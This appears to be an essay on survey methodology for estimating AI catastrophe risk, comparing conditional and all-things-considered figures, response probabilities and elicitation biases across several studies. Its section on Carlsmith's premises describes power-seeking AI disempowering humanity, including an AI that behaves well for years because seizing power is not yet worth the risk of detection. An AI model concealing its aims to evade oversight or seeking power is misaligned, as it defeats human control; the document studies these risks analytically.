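The pilot gives some reassurance that the phrase's general meaning was clear. It also caught a different problem, a threshold for catastrophic financial loss that was too low, which the researchers then raised from $10 billion to $100 billion. But six people can agree that mitigations are "realistic" while imagining quite different ones, and written comments in the main survey suggest that experts imagined different ones too. On toxic content, one expert listed better default filters, content moderation, labels on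 synthetic media, pressure from advertisers and targeted enforcement against harassment. On discrimination, another listed bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulation. Mitigations should vary with the risk, but these two lists also differ in how much they rely on governments, which the scenario doesn't specify.

A bigger ambiguity is whether the scenario assumes that the efforts work. The expert on discrimination kept a 20% chance of severe harm partly because the measures might be "unevenly applied, insufficiently enforced, or circumvented by competitive pressures". This expert was estimating the risk if people try to mitigate, but someone else might assume that the mitigations are in place and working. The researchers' descriptions allow both readings. They define the scenario as one in which organisations and governments make efforts, but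 in the abstract they describe a scenario in which "pragmatic mitigations are implemented".

Later rounds may have reduced the problem, since experts could read one another's comments before revising their answers. On misalignment, for example, the summary they saw included several experts' doubts that current pragmatic approaches would be enough. But reading the comments may also have drawn answers together without giving experts a shared idea of the policies. The brief description was a reasonable choice for a survey that needed one wording for 24 risks. For a question about a single risk, the researchers could have listed two or three measures without any numbers, with much less worry about anchoring.

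### From two scenarios to one estimate

Each of the panel's figures assumes one scenario, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Nobody can calculate that estimate from the panel's answers, because the researchers didn't ask how likely each scenario was.

With a probability for each scenario, the calculation would be simple. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Business as Usual has a 60% chance and Pragmatic Mitigations has the other 40%. By the law of total probability, the all-things-considered risk of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities is:

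0.6 × 21.5% + 0.4 × 12% = 17.7%

Other weights give other answers. The table repeats the calculation for four risks, with Business as Usual at 20%, 60% and 80%.

| Risk | 20% Business as Usual | 60% Business as Usual | 80% Business as Usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 13.9% | 17.7% | 19.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 13.8% | 17.4% | 19.2% |
| Misalignment | 10.6% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
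| Competitive dynamics | 8.9% | 12.8% | 14.7% |

The pair seems useful even without the weights. If one of the two scenarios must happen, the overall risk from dangerous capabilities lies between 12% and 21.5%, so a reader who can't choose a weight can still quote that range.

But other futures are possible. Governments might agree to pause development of the most powerful systems. A pause would be expensive, so it probably doesn't count as a pragmatic, cost-effective effort, and the researchers mention moratoria as a different approach for risks that ordinary mitigation can't reduce. Things could also get worse than Business as Usual if companies dropped existing safeguards or governments repealed laws. The researchers warn that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation.

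If such futures are unlikely, leaving them out matters little. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance and would cut the risk to 4%, and a rollback of safeguards has a 10% chance and would raise it to 35%. If the remaining 80% is split between the two surveyed scenarios in the same 60:40 ratio, the overall risk is 18.1%, close to the 17.7% from those two scenarios alone, because the effects of the pause and the rollback nearly cancel out.

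The effects of a rollback and a pause don't cancel out for an expert who thinks one is much more likely than the other. An expert who gives a rollback a 50% chance, Business as Usual 30% and Pragmatic Mitigations 20% should put the overall risk at about 26%, above both of the panel's figures. An expert who gives a pause 50%, Business as Usual 20% and Pragmatic Mitigations 30% should put it at about 10%, below both. The overall risk can therefore fall outside the range from 12% to 21.5%. To calculate it, a survey would need scenarios that cover every possible future, which in practice means adding one for "anything else".

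It is also hard to ask experts for the weights, because the scenarios fail the clarity test. Many organisations already make some cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, so the scenario in which existing practices continue overlaps with the one in which organisations make pragmatic efforts. If an expert gave Pragmatic Mitigations a 40% chance, nobody could tell whether that scenario had happened.

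The experts would also choose different weights, so applying their average weight to their average answers can give a different result from averaging their all-things-considered estimates. Suppose a panel includes two experts, Fatima and George, whose average answers match the whole panel's for dangerous capabilities. Fatima gives 32% under Business as Usual and 14% under Pragmatic Mitigations, so she thinks mitigation would help a great deal. George gives 11% and 10%, so he thinks it would hardly matter. If Fatima puts the chance of Business as Usual at 90% and George puts it at 30%, their average weight is 60%, and the simple calculation gives 17.7%. Their all-things-considered estimates are 30.2% and 10.3%, which average 20.3%. If they swapped weights, that average would be 15.2%.

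Combining the panel's average risks with its average scenario probabilities can give the wrong overall figure, because the people who expect mitigation to reduce the risk most may also be the ones who think mitigation most or least likely. The averages don't show whether this is so. To get an overall figure, a survey should ask the same people for the risk under each scenario and the probability of each scenario, calculate each person's overall risk, and then average the results.

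The Delphi figures also don't give the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens. The researchers note that they did not assess this and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some events also fall under two headings, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. For someone who held the panel's average beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe under Business as Usual would be at least 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one. The chance can't exceed the sum of the 24 figures, but that sum is more than 100%, so it gives no useful upper limit.

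### Named safeguards against an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, paired its questions differently, by naming the measures that respondents should assume. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, became more capable, and if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards.

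| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of stronger AI. The last row assumes two kinds of safeguard. AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and guard against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving answers its developers have tried to block. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products to screen customers and orders. Stronger AI raises the forecast from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the two safeguards together bring it down to 0.4%, undoing about nine-tenths of the increase.

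The Institute's approach is in some ways a better guide to policy than the Delphi pair. An observer in 2028 could check whether a country required DNA companies to screen their orders, and a legislator who read the result would know which law the experts had in mind. None of the measures involves a number that might anchor respondents. The approach also shows that a question can specify a response without relying on a vague phrase or a percentage of GDP.

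Naming the safeguards in a question leaves some ambiguity, because protection against jailbreaking can be strong or weak and a screening law can go unenforced. The estimate applies only to the package named, so a government considering a different measure learns little from it. The proportional fall was larger in the study that named safeguards, 68% against 44% for dangerous capabilities in the Delphi study, but this isn't evidence that respondents consider named safeguards more effective. The two studies asked different experts about different events over different periods, and one reports medians and the other means.

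The 0.3% that the Institute calls a baseline is the experts' unconditional estimate, so it allows for whatever AI progress and safeguards they expected by 2028. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, and at 0.3% overall, can't consistently put the chance that AI does so in time above 20%. Otherwise that possibility alone would push the overall risk above 0.3%.

A conditional estimate can stay useful after an all-things-considered estimate has gone out of date. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but by April 2025 the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. The 0.3% therefore rested partly on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The conditional 1.5% did not depend on that forecast in the same way, so it is probably the better guide to what the experts would have said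 after hearing the news.

The 1.25% is harder to interpret because the condition, as the Institute describes it, covers what AI enables non-experts to do but not which safeguards exist. The experts may therefore have allowed for some chance of safeguards when they answered. If they did, their estimate of the risk with no safeguards must be higher than 1.25%. For example, an expert who gives 1.25% overall in that scenario and 0.4% with both safeguards, and who thinks there is a 50% chance of having both safeguards and otherwise neither, would have to put the risk without them at 2.1%, because the average of 2.1% and 0.4% is 1.25%. With a 20% chance of safeguards, it would be about 1.5%. A third question, about the same AI with neither safeguard in place, would have settled this.

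### Current law and expected policy in the emissions survey

Climate economists came closer to asking one panel for both a no-new-intervention figure and an all-things-considered figure. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey run by Resources for the Future, a research organisation. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies use it to judge whether rules such as fuel economy standards are worth their cost. The damage depends on future global emissions, which depend on policy.

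In July and August 2021, the team interviewed ten experts on energy, the economy and climate policy, each for about two hours by video. Using a protocol that Rennert and colleagues published in an appendix, the team asked for ranges of future emissions in two cases. In the "Evolving Policies" case, policy would develop as the expert expected, and in the "Current Laws and Regulations" case, it would stay as already set in law. In both cases, experts were to allow for the changes in technology and fuel use that they expected.

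The second case is a no-new-intervention baseline with a cutoff date. It counted recent government actions only if the rules for carrying them out were available by 2 August 2021. Experts had to leave out proposed laws and any parts of enacted laws that still needed funding or detailed rules. A baseline that counts every law already adopted would include those parts. Either choice is workable as long as the question states it.

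In the first case, each expert gave an all-things-considered range for emissions that accounted for the possible policies, rather than picking one policy scenario as likely. For 2050, 2100, 2150, 2200 and 2300, the experts estimated a minimum, a maximum and the values they thought emissions had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

Rennert and colleagues argue that the social cost of carbon should rest on the best estimate of future emissions, including every future policy "except the one under analysis". Such a figure falls between the two kinds discussed so far. A government deciding on one rule needs to know what will happen without that rule, given that others may still be made. Similarly, a legislator considering an AI licensing law might want to know the risk without that law but with everything else that governments and companies are likely to do. Neither Delphi scenario provides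 that estimate.

The emissions results in the article and its appendix all cover the Evolving Policies case, so the most interesting comparison, with the experts' ranges for current law, is missing. Each expert was asked for about 400 numbers across the two cases, which may have been a lot for one interview. The published results do show that experts who count future policy can still disagree widely. For a future with middling economic growth, their median estimates of carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 ran from 15 to 45 billion tonnes, or from less than half the current level to more than 30% above it. Yet they often gave similar reasons, with policy and technology as the main influences.

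The other instruction, to leave something out, seems hard to follow. In interviews for the same project, the team had asked ten economists to estimate long-run economic growth without the effects of further climate change and without further efforts to cut emissions, because the model would add climate damage later. Only two gave adjusted figures, and the adjustments were generally minor. Several others said that climate change was a major reason for their low-growth estimates but that they couldn't systematically remove its effect, because it was linked to too many other uncertain factors.

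An AI expert could have the same difficulty. Someone whose estimate already reflects a general sense that society will cope may not be able to say what that estimate would be if society did nothing new. They might answer a no-new-intervention question with their all-things-considered figure, or subtract a round amount from it. The gap between the two answers would then be a poorer measure of the expected effect of policy than it appears. A researcher could check for this by asking respondents which societal responses they had excluded.

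In 2050, people will be able to check the Evolving Policies ranges against actual emissions, but they could check the Current Laws ranges only if governments had stopped making climate policy after August 2021. To judge the experts sooner, the team asked 11 questions with known answers that the experts were unlikely to remember, such as how much China's use of energy per unit of output had changed since 1990. Five of the ten experts met the usual standard of statistical accuracy. These questions test how well experts judge their own uncertainty, which matters for both cases, but not how well they imagine a world without new laws.

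Rennert and colleagues combined forecasts conditional on economic growth into one overall range, a step that the Delphi study lacks. They asked the emissions experts for a separate range at each of five levels of income per person, from very low to very high. They had already estimated how likely different growth paths were by combining the economists' answers with a statistical model. They then drew 10,000 growth paths according to those probabilities, found the emissions that the experts expected on each, and pooled the results. This is the law of total probability with many conditions instead of two, and the growth estimates supply the probability of each.

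Growth is easier to handle than society's response to AI because it runs along a single scale. The team could therefore fill in the values between the five levels the experts had considered. A screening law and a pause in AI training don't lie on a common scale. Doing the same calculation for AI would mean defining a few distinct responses, then asking for the risk under each combination that matters and the probability of that combination.

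## How can the probability of a response be elicited separately?

The Delphi study lacked one ingredient for an overall estimate, the response probability, meaning the probability that a defined societal response happens by a defined date. A survey can elicit it and combine it with the risks in five steps:

1. List the possible responses so that exactly one entry on the list will turn out to be true.
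2. Give each entry an actor, a threshold and a date.
3. Ask for the probability of each entry.
4. Ask for the risk of catastrophe in the futures where each entry is true.
5. Multiply, add up the products, and show the respondent the total.

### Categories that cover every future

Suppose a survey about human extinction caused by AI before 2050 lists three possible responses: governments set no binding limits on AI, the main developer countries adopt binding safety rules, or an enforced international halt stops companies from training more powerful systems. The second and third responses overlap, because a halt would also bind the main developer countries. None of the three covers a world in which the United States passes a strict law and China does not.

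The designers can remove the overlap by ranking the categories and counting only the strictest one that applies. They can close the gap by making the last category "anything less".

| Category | What is true at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| Enforced halt | A treaty in force forbids the United States, China and their companies to train any AI system with more than a stated amount of computation, and inspectors are checking data centres |
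| Binding rules | There is no such treaty, but in both countries a law in force forbids companies to release such a system until a government body has approved its safety tests |
| Anything less | Neither of the above |

The name of the last category matters because the category includes a law in only one of the two countries and voluntary promises by companies, as well as complete inaction. If the designers called it "no binding limits", respondents would probably imagine less action than it allows. A treaty that comes into force in 2040 also belongs there, so respondents have to allow for late action when they estimate the risk in this category. The designers also need a rule for catastrophes that happen before the end of 2035, such as using the category that applied the day before the catastrophe.

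The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of writing questions this precise. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. They drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" even though the event the interviewee had in mind had not happened, or "no" even though it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made either answer nearly certain. The same adjustment is useful for questions about responses, because a category that everyone puts at 0% makes the survey longer without adding information.

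### Recombining one person's answers

Suppose Hana takes the survey. Before she sees the categories, she answers a direct question about the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2050, and she says 8%. She then answers the questions about each category.

| Category | Probability | Risk of extinction in that category | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Binding rules | 35% | 6% | 2.1% |
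| Anything less | 60% | 15% | 9.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.2% |

Hana now sees that her answers imply 11.2%, not 8%. Either number could better reflect what she believes. She might decide that the 8% was a hasty guess. Or she might notice that she had pictured "anything less" as nobody doing anything, and lower the 15% to 11%, which brings the total to 8.8%. The survey should let her change any of her answers and keep the original ones, so researchers can see which kind of answer people tend to revise.

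McCaslin and colleagues did much the same with seven sceptical superforecasters. They asked about all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions. Exactly one combination must occur, so they made sure that each person's probabilities added up to 100%. They also showed each person the overall risk their answers implied. In a separate survey about single events, the software asked respondents to revise their answers if the probability of an event times the risk given that event exceeded their overall risk. That check would have flagged Hana's answers, because 60% of 15% is 9%, which is more than her overall risk of 8%.

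Each person's answers have to be recombined separately, as the example of Fatima and George showed. McCaslin and colleagues instead averaged the seven people's probabilities for each combination, averaged their risks separately, and recombined the averages. This gave an extinction risk of 0.94%, compared with an average of 0.25% in their earlier survey. Since that survey, two of the seven had raised their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs. Those two increases could raise the group's average to only about 0.8%, so the separate averaging probably accounts for the rest of the rise.

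### Responses before and after a warning

Binding rules that governments adopt in 2028 out of caution have more time to work than the same rules adopted in 2034 after an AI system has killed thousands of people, though governments may enforce the later rules more strictly. The accident is also evidence that AI systems are dangerous. A respondent who sees only "binding rules" has to average over both histories, so the list needs a branch for warning events, meaning visible failures of AI that do serious harm but fall short of the catastrophe.

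The table below splits Hana's revised answers according to what happens by the end of 2035. It merges the halt and the binding rules into "limits" to keep the list short.

| What happens | Probability | Risk of extinction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits come with no warning before them | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| A warning comes, and then limits | 30% | 6% | 1.8% |
| A warning comes, but no limits follow | 20% | 21% | 4.2% |
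| Neither comes | 40% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.8% |

Nearly half of Hana's total risk comes from the one future in five in which a warning comes but governments set no limits. The shorter list didn't show this because it counted that future under "anything less". The new table also shows that she thinks limits are 60% likely after a warning and 20% likely without one. Two people could agree on both numbers and still disagree about the overall chance of limits because one of them expects no warning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives a reason to expect none. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release because seizing power is not yet worth the risk of detection.

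The fixed date causes a problem because a warning in December 2035 would leave no time for limits to follow, and so would count as ignored. The designers could instead ask whether limits come into force within three years of the warning, and set the cut-off date for warnings earlier.

The definition of a warning should leave out how people react to it. In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the non-profit Future of Life Institute held a workshop on policies to reduce AI risk. Its report defines a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that leads a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern. An observer could check that easily. But a disaster that every government ignored would not count, so the definition removes some of the worst cases from the branch where warnings go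 unheeded. One of the conditional-tree questions has the same problem, because it counts an AI system's attempt to gain power only if the developers then try to disable or destroy the system. A threshold based on deaths or damage would be cleaner.

The workshop also shows how closely people tie a response to a warning. Around 20 forecasters and experts worked with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. In one group's story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries. Press coverage pushes governments towards a pause, and the United States leads the way to a treaty against very large training runs, which China joins because it gains access to advanced chips. Someone who found the blackmail plot far-fetched might give this scenario a low probability while still believing that governments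 would act after a disaster of that size. Asking separately about the warning and the response to it would reveal that belief.

The numbers from the workshop are weaker evidence. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus describes the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them. For policies on AI hardware, the participants forecast the number of organisations at the forefront of AI, not the risk of catastrophe. They gave chances of 51% and 68% that there would be more than ten such organisations in 2030, presumably with and without the policies respectively.

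McCaslin and colleagues got risk estimates for a warning combined with a failed response. The question their superforecasters found most informative was whether, by 2050, AI systems would cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and an expert panel would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. On average, the superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and thought extinction 23 times as likely if it happened, though one person's strong opinion had a large effect on the average.

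An answer of 6% doesn't show whether the respondent thought the disaster unlikely or expected the world to respond well to it. Someone who gives the disaster a 30% chance, and a poor response to it a 20% chance, arrives at about 6%. So does someone who puts those chances at 7% and 86%, but that person has far less confidence in governments. Two questions would distinguish them, one about the chance of the disaster and one about the chance of a poor response if it happens.

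### The risks that give the wrong total

The risks in Hana's tables are conditional probabilities. If a survey asks for interventional probabilities instead, the multiplication in the last step gives the wrong answer.

Erik, from the earlier example, thinks a response has a 38% chance. He puts the risk at 16.4% if someone withheld the response whatever happened, and at 6.7% if someone guaranteed it. Weighting those interventional figures by the response probability gives:

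0.62 × 16.4% + 0.38 × 6.7% = 12.7%

But Erik's all-things-considered figure is 9.1%. The conditional figures, 6.65% without a response and 13% with one, give the right total:

0.62 × 6.65% + 0.38 × 13% = 9.1%

The 12.7% would be correct if society were 38% likely to respond whether alignment was hard or easy. But Erik expects a response 80% of the time when alignment is hard, which is when a response helps most, cutting the risk from 50% to 20%. In 10,000 futures, spreading the responses evenly gives 378 too many catastrophes where alignment is hard and 13 too few where it is easy, a net excess of 365.

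The error can also go the other way. If Erik expected a response 20% of the time when alignment is hard and 80% when it is easy, the interventional figures would give 10.4%, but the true figure would be 14.0%. Subtracting a standard amount therefore would not correct the error.

So only conditional risks may be recombined with a single response probability. A legislator still needs interventional risks to judge what a law would achieve, and a survey can ask for them too, but it should leave them out of the sum unless the respondent also gives the response probability separately for each degree of danger. Erik would then put the risk at 26% when alignment is hard and 1.8% when it is easy, and weighting those by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 9.1% again.

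McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so the risks in those trees are suitable for recombination but not as estimates of what a response would do.

A related mistake can arise when respondents give ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of cyberattacks that use AI into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage done. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them into a range for the total. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods for combining the parts of a safety argument often make the questionable assumption that the parts are independent. The same method would suit a response tree. But if the computer drew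 Erik's response probability without regard to how hard alignment was in that draw, it would treat responses and danger as unrelated, and the total would again be too high.

### When the response is spread along a chain

Some published work splits the risk from AI into steps without making the societal response one of them. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or military strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. He gave each of his six premises a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, so that he could multiply them.

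The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives his original figures and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
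| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
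| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He describes how society might correct the problem after a serious incident. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and a frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans. He notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have held off from cloning humans. He adds that correction could fail if AI advances too quickly for anyone to learn from early failures, or if safe methods cost so much that careful developers fall behind reckless ones.

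These possibilities affect three of his premises. Regulation and liability make a doubtful system less tempting to release, which lowers the probability of the third. The chance that people respond to early warnings is one of his main reasons for not putting the fourth above 65%. For the fifth, he allows that the world might get "its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage. His probability of a societal response is therefore built into those three probabilities, and a reader can't extract it. One reviewer of his report suggested making warning shots a separate variable.

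The 40% for the fifth premise could come from someone who thinks a strong response has a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk of disempowerment from 65% to 15%. It could also come from someone who is sure there will be a response and thinks it would fail 40% of the time. A government deciding whether to prepare a response would draw different conclusions from these two beliefs.

The table shows roughly where the disagreement lies. The superforecasters gave the first three premises together about twice the probability that Carlsmith did. For the fourth and fifth together, he had 26% and they had about 1.25%, which is lower by a factor of about 21. Correction matters in both of those premises, so different expectations about how society would respond may explain much of the gap. But both premises also depend on how capable the systems are, and the superforecasters may have thought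 AI less able to take power. A separate question about the response would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a shorter chain. They estimate the probability of doom, which for them means extinction or permanent disempowerment, from four parts. Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over the most important decisions, *p*₃ that its goals then conflict with human welfare, and *p*₄ that goals which started out good go wrong later and the AI will not correct them:

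p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody had elicited expert estimates of the four parts, so they made up values to match the overall estimates of well-known people. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%, and setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. A response that halved *p*₄ would lower these nearly equal totals to about 16% and 14%. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters had estimated similar parts, though with different definitions.

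None of the four parts is a societal response either. A halt would lower *p*₁, a law requiring human control of major decisions would lower *p*₂, and safety research would lower *p*₃ and *p*₄. If researchers elicit these values without telling respondents what to assume about society, each of the four questions will be ambiguous in the same way as a question that doesn't state the societal response.

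### Long chains and low estimates

Carlsmith discusses the worry that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, their product is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 80% each time gets 26%. When estimating a later step, people may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. The catastrophe might also happen even if one of the steps fails, so the product is only a lower bound.

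The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median estimates for the separate steps. This gap could come from combining the group's answers and not from a bias in any one person, because the product of the medians can differ from the median product even when everyone is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two steps at 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%, but the median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%.

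Direct estimates have their own bias. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was 50% red. The first bet has a 48% chance of winning and the second has 50%. People seem to judge a series of events by the probability of each event, so if multiplying the separate probabilities gives a lower answer than a direct estimate, it may be correcting an overestimate.

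Carlsmith tested his estimate by rewriting his six-premise argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated the premises positively, in terms of humanity avoiding each step. He admits that this does little to rule out bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The problem is smaller for a list of responses, because the categories are alternatives rather than successive steps. Hana multiplies only two numbers for each category, then adds the products. Her probabilities for the categories must sum to 100%, so if she gives one too little, the others get too much. The list also covers every future, so the total leaves out no route to catastrophe. These advantages shrink as designers add branches for warnings, dates and countries.

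### Long lists and inflated estimates

Listing cases separately can raise probability estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than the event itself, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. They asked Stanford students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the answers added up to 73%.

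A survey that listed treaties, licensing laws, liability rules and company pauses one by one would probably get a higher total for "some response" than a survey that asked about a response in general. This would make the estimate of all-things-considered risk too low. Listing many ways for AI to cause extinction would make the estimate too high for the same reason. This may have happened with the seven superforecasters who considered 16 combinations, two of whom ended up with much higher estimates than before. McCaslin and colleagues say that either the exercise or events in the intervening months could explain the increase.

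Making the answers add up to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people lean towards dividing probability evenly among the categories they see. Someone with no opinion about AI policy might give an enforced halt 33% because it is one of three boxes. If the boxes are "halt", "rules" and "anything less", two of the three are responses, so an even split puts two-thirds of the probability on a response. Splitting "anything less" into "a law in one country" and "no law in either" would change that share.

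Leaving cases out causes the opposite error. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When some of the main branches were left out, people moved only a small part of those branches' probability to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An "anything else" option is needed for the probabilities to add up to 100%, but respondents will probably assign it too little.

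Researchers can reduce these effects by asking first how likely any limits are, then how likely a halt is if there are limits. Each question has only two possible answers, so adding more kinds of limit later does not change the first question. Researchers can also give randomly chosen groups different lists and measure how much the total changes. If a list inflated Hana's estimate of the chance of a response by the same proportion as in Tversky and Koehler's example, it would rise from 40% to 50%. With her risks of 11% without limits and 5.5% with them, her total risk would fall only from 8.8% to 8.2%.

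### Judging politics

Respondents may also be poor judges of whether governments will act. In the 2023 debate, the worried participants and the sceptics were 70 percentage points apart on whether the United States would require testing before deployment, so at least one group must have been very wrong.

Anyone who gives an all-things-considered probability of catastrophe has to guess how likely the response is, whether or not a survey asks. Asking for that guess separately lets other people check it. A forecast about whether a law will be in force by 2035 can be checked long before 2050, and a survey can add questions about 2028 or 2030 to find out sooner who judges politics well.

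An error in the response probability also has a limited effect on the total, which changes by the size of the error times the difference between the two risks. If Hana's 40% should have been 60%, her total is too high by 0.2 × 5.5, or 1.1 percentage points. The same error would shift the total by nine points for someone who put the risk at 50% without limits and 5% with them.

Multiplying AI researchers' conditional risks by political forecasters' response probabilities would mix two sets of beliefs that may not fit together. A conditional risk already depends on when the respondent expects governments to act, which is why swapping Erik's two response probabilities made his risk given no response about five times as high. It is safer to show the forecasters' numbers and reasons to the AI researchers, who can then give their own response probabilities and conditional risks.

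## Which figure should be reported, and does publishing it change it?

A survey that asks for the risk under each societal response, and for the probability of each response, gets several numbers from every respondent. Newspapers and governments will usually quote only one. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether any single number should be reported alone, and they argue mostly about the all-things-considered figure.

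### The argument over p(doom)

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, says he wants people to stop trading p(doom) numbers. He thinks people need to know the risk for each course of action, or "action-conditional doom". He adds that people with the same p(doom) may have very different ideas of how AI will develop, and that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully. In practice, he says, it works like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

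Yudkowsky would rather ask: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" His question sets an acceptable level of risk and asks for the response, whereas the Delphi study's paired scenario questions set the response and asked for the risk. If one person answers "a worldwide ban on training larger systems" and another answers "nothing", a legislator can see at once what they disagree about.

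His question fails the clarity test, as several commenters explained. One asked whose policy he meant, since it could be a United Nations treaty, American regulation or a change of heart at the top AI companies. Another noted that every policy leaves some risk, and asked whether he meant 50%, 10%, 1% or 0%. A third doubted that any one policy is both necessary and sufficient, because several might each work. A question writer could fix most of this by asking for the least restrictive set of government policies that would bring the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. But the answers would be descriptions of policies, which nobody can average or put into the law of total probability.

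In a comment on *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complains instead that p(doom) isn't conditional on anything people do about AI, even though effective global regulation might make the risk much lower. He thinks this creates "a sense of fatalistic futility", as if the number were a constant of physics.

Miller offers no evidence that the number has this effect. Strictly, an all-things-considered figure gives no reason for fatalism, because it already counts the efforts the forecaster expects people to make. But readers rarely see that assumption, so Miller's worry is plausible. Ord makes his assumption visible by giving two numbers. Anyone who sees 1 in 6 next to 1 in 3 for business as usual can tell that he expects people's efforts to halve the risk.

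Other commenters defended the overall figure. One called the probability of an AI takeover a "totally reasonable question" and thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing the risk. But the same commenter said the most valuable numbers in practice are the chances of a bad outcome given how misaligned AI is and how people try to reduce the risk, because those help in deciding which possible futures to work on.

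Another commenter liked numbers because people can check them against one another. That is probably the best reason for a survey to ask for an overall figure even if it never publishes one. Hana would not have discovered that her answers were inconsistent if she hadn't given an overall estimate first.

The post's author suggests separating the all-things-considered risk from the risk if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build it, so the second number could greatly overstate the danger, and that people would quote it as a forecast. Climate scientists had the same trouble with "business as usual" scenarios.

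### Matching the figure to the decision

Much of this dispute goes away once it is clear what someone wants to do with the number.

Someone deciding whether to act needs to know how much acting would change the risk. Ben's 12% came from a 50% chance of a response and risks of 20% without one and 4% with one. Suppose Ivan also says 12% and also thinks a response is 50% likely, but puts the risk at 13% without it and 11% with it. If a campaign raised the chance of a response from 50% to 60%, and did so equally in dangerous and safe futures, it would cut the risk by 1.6 percentage points by Ben's estimates and by 0.2 by Ivan's. The campaign is therefore eight times as valuable by Ben's estimates, which a reader couldn't learn from the 12% alone.

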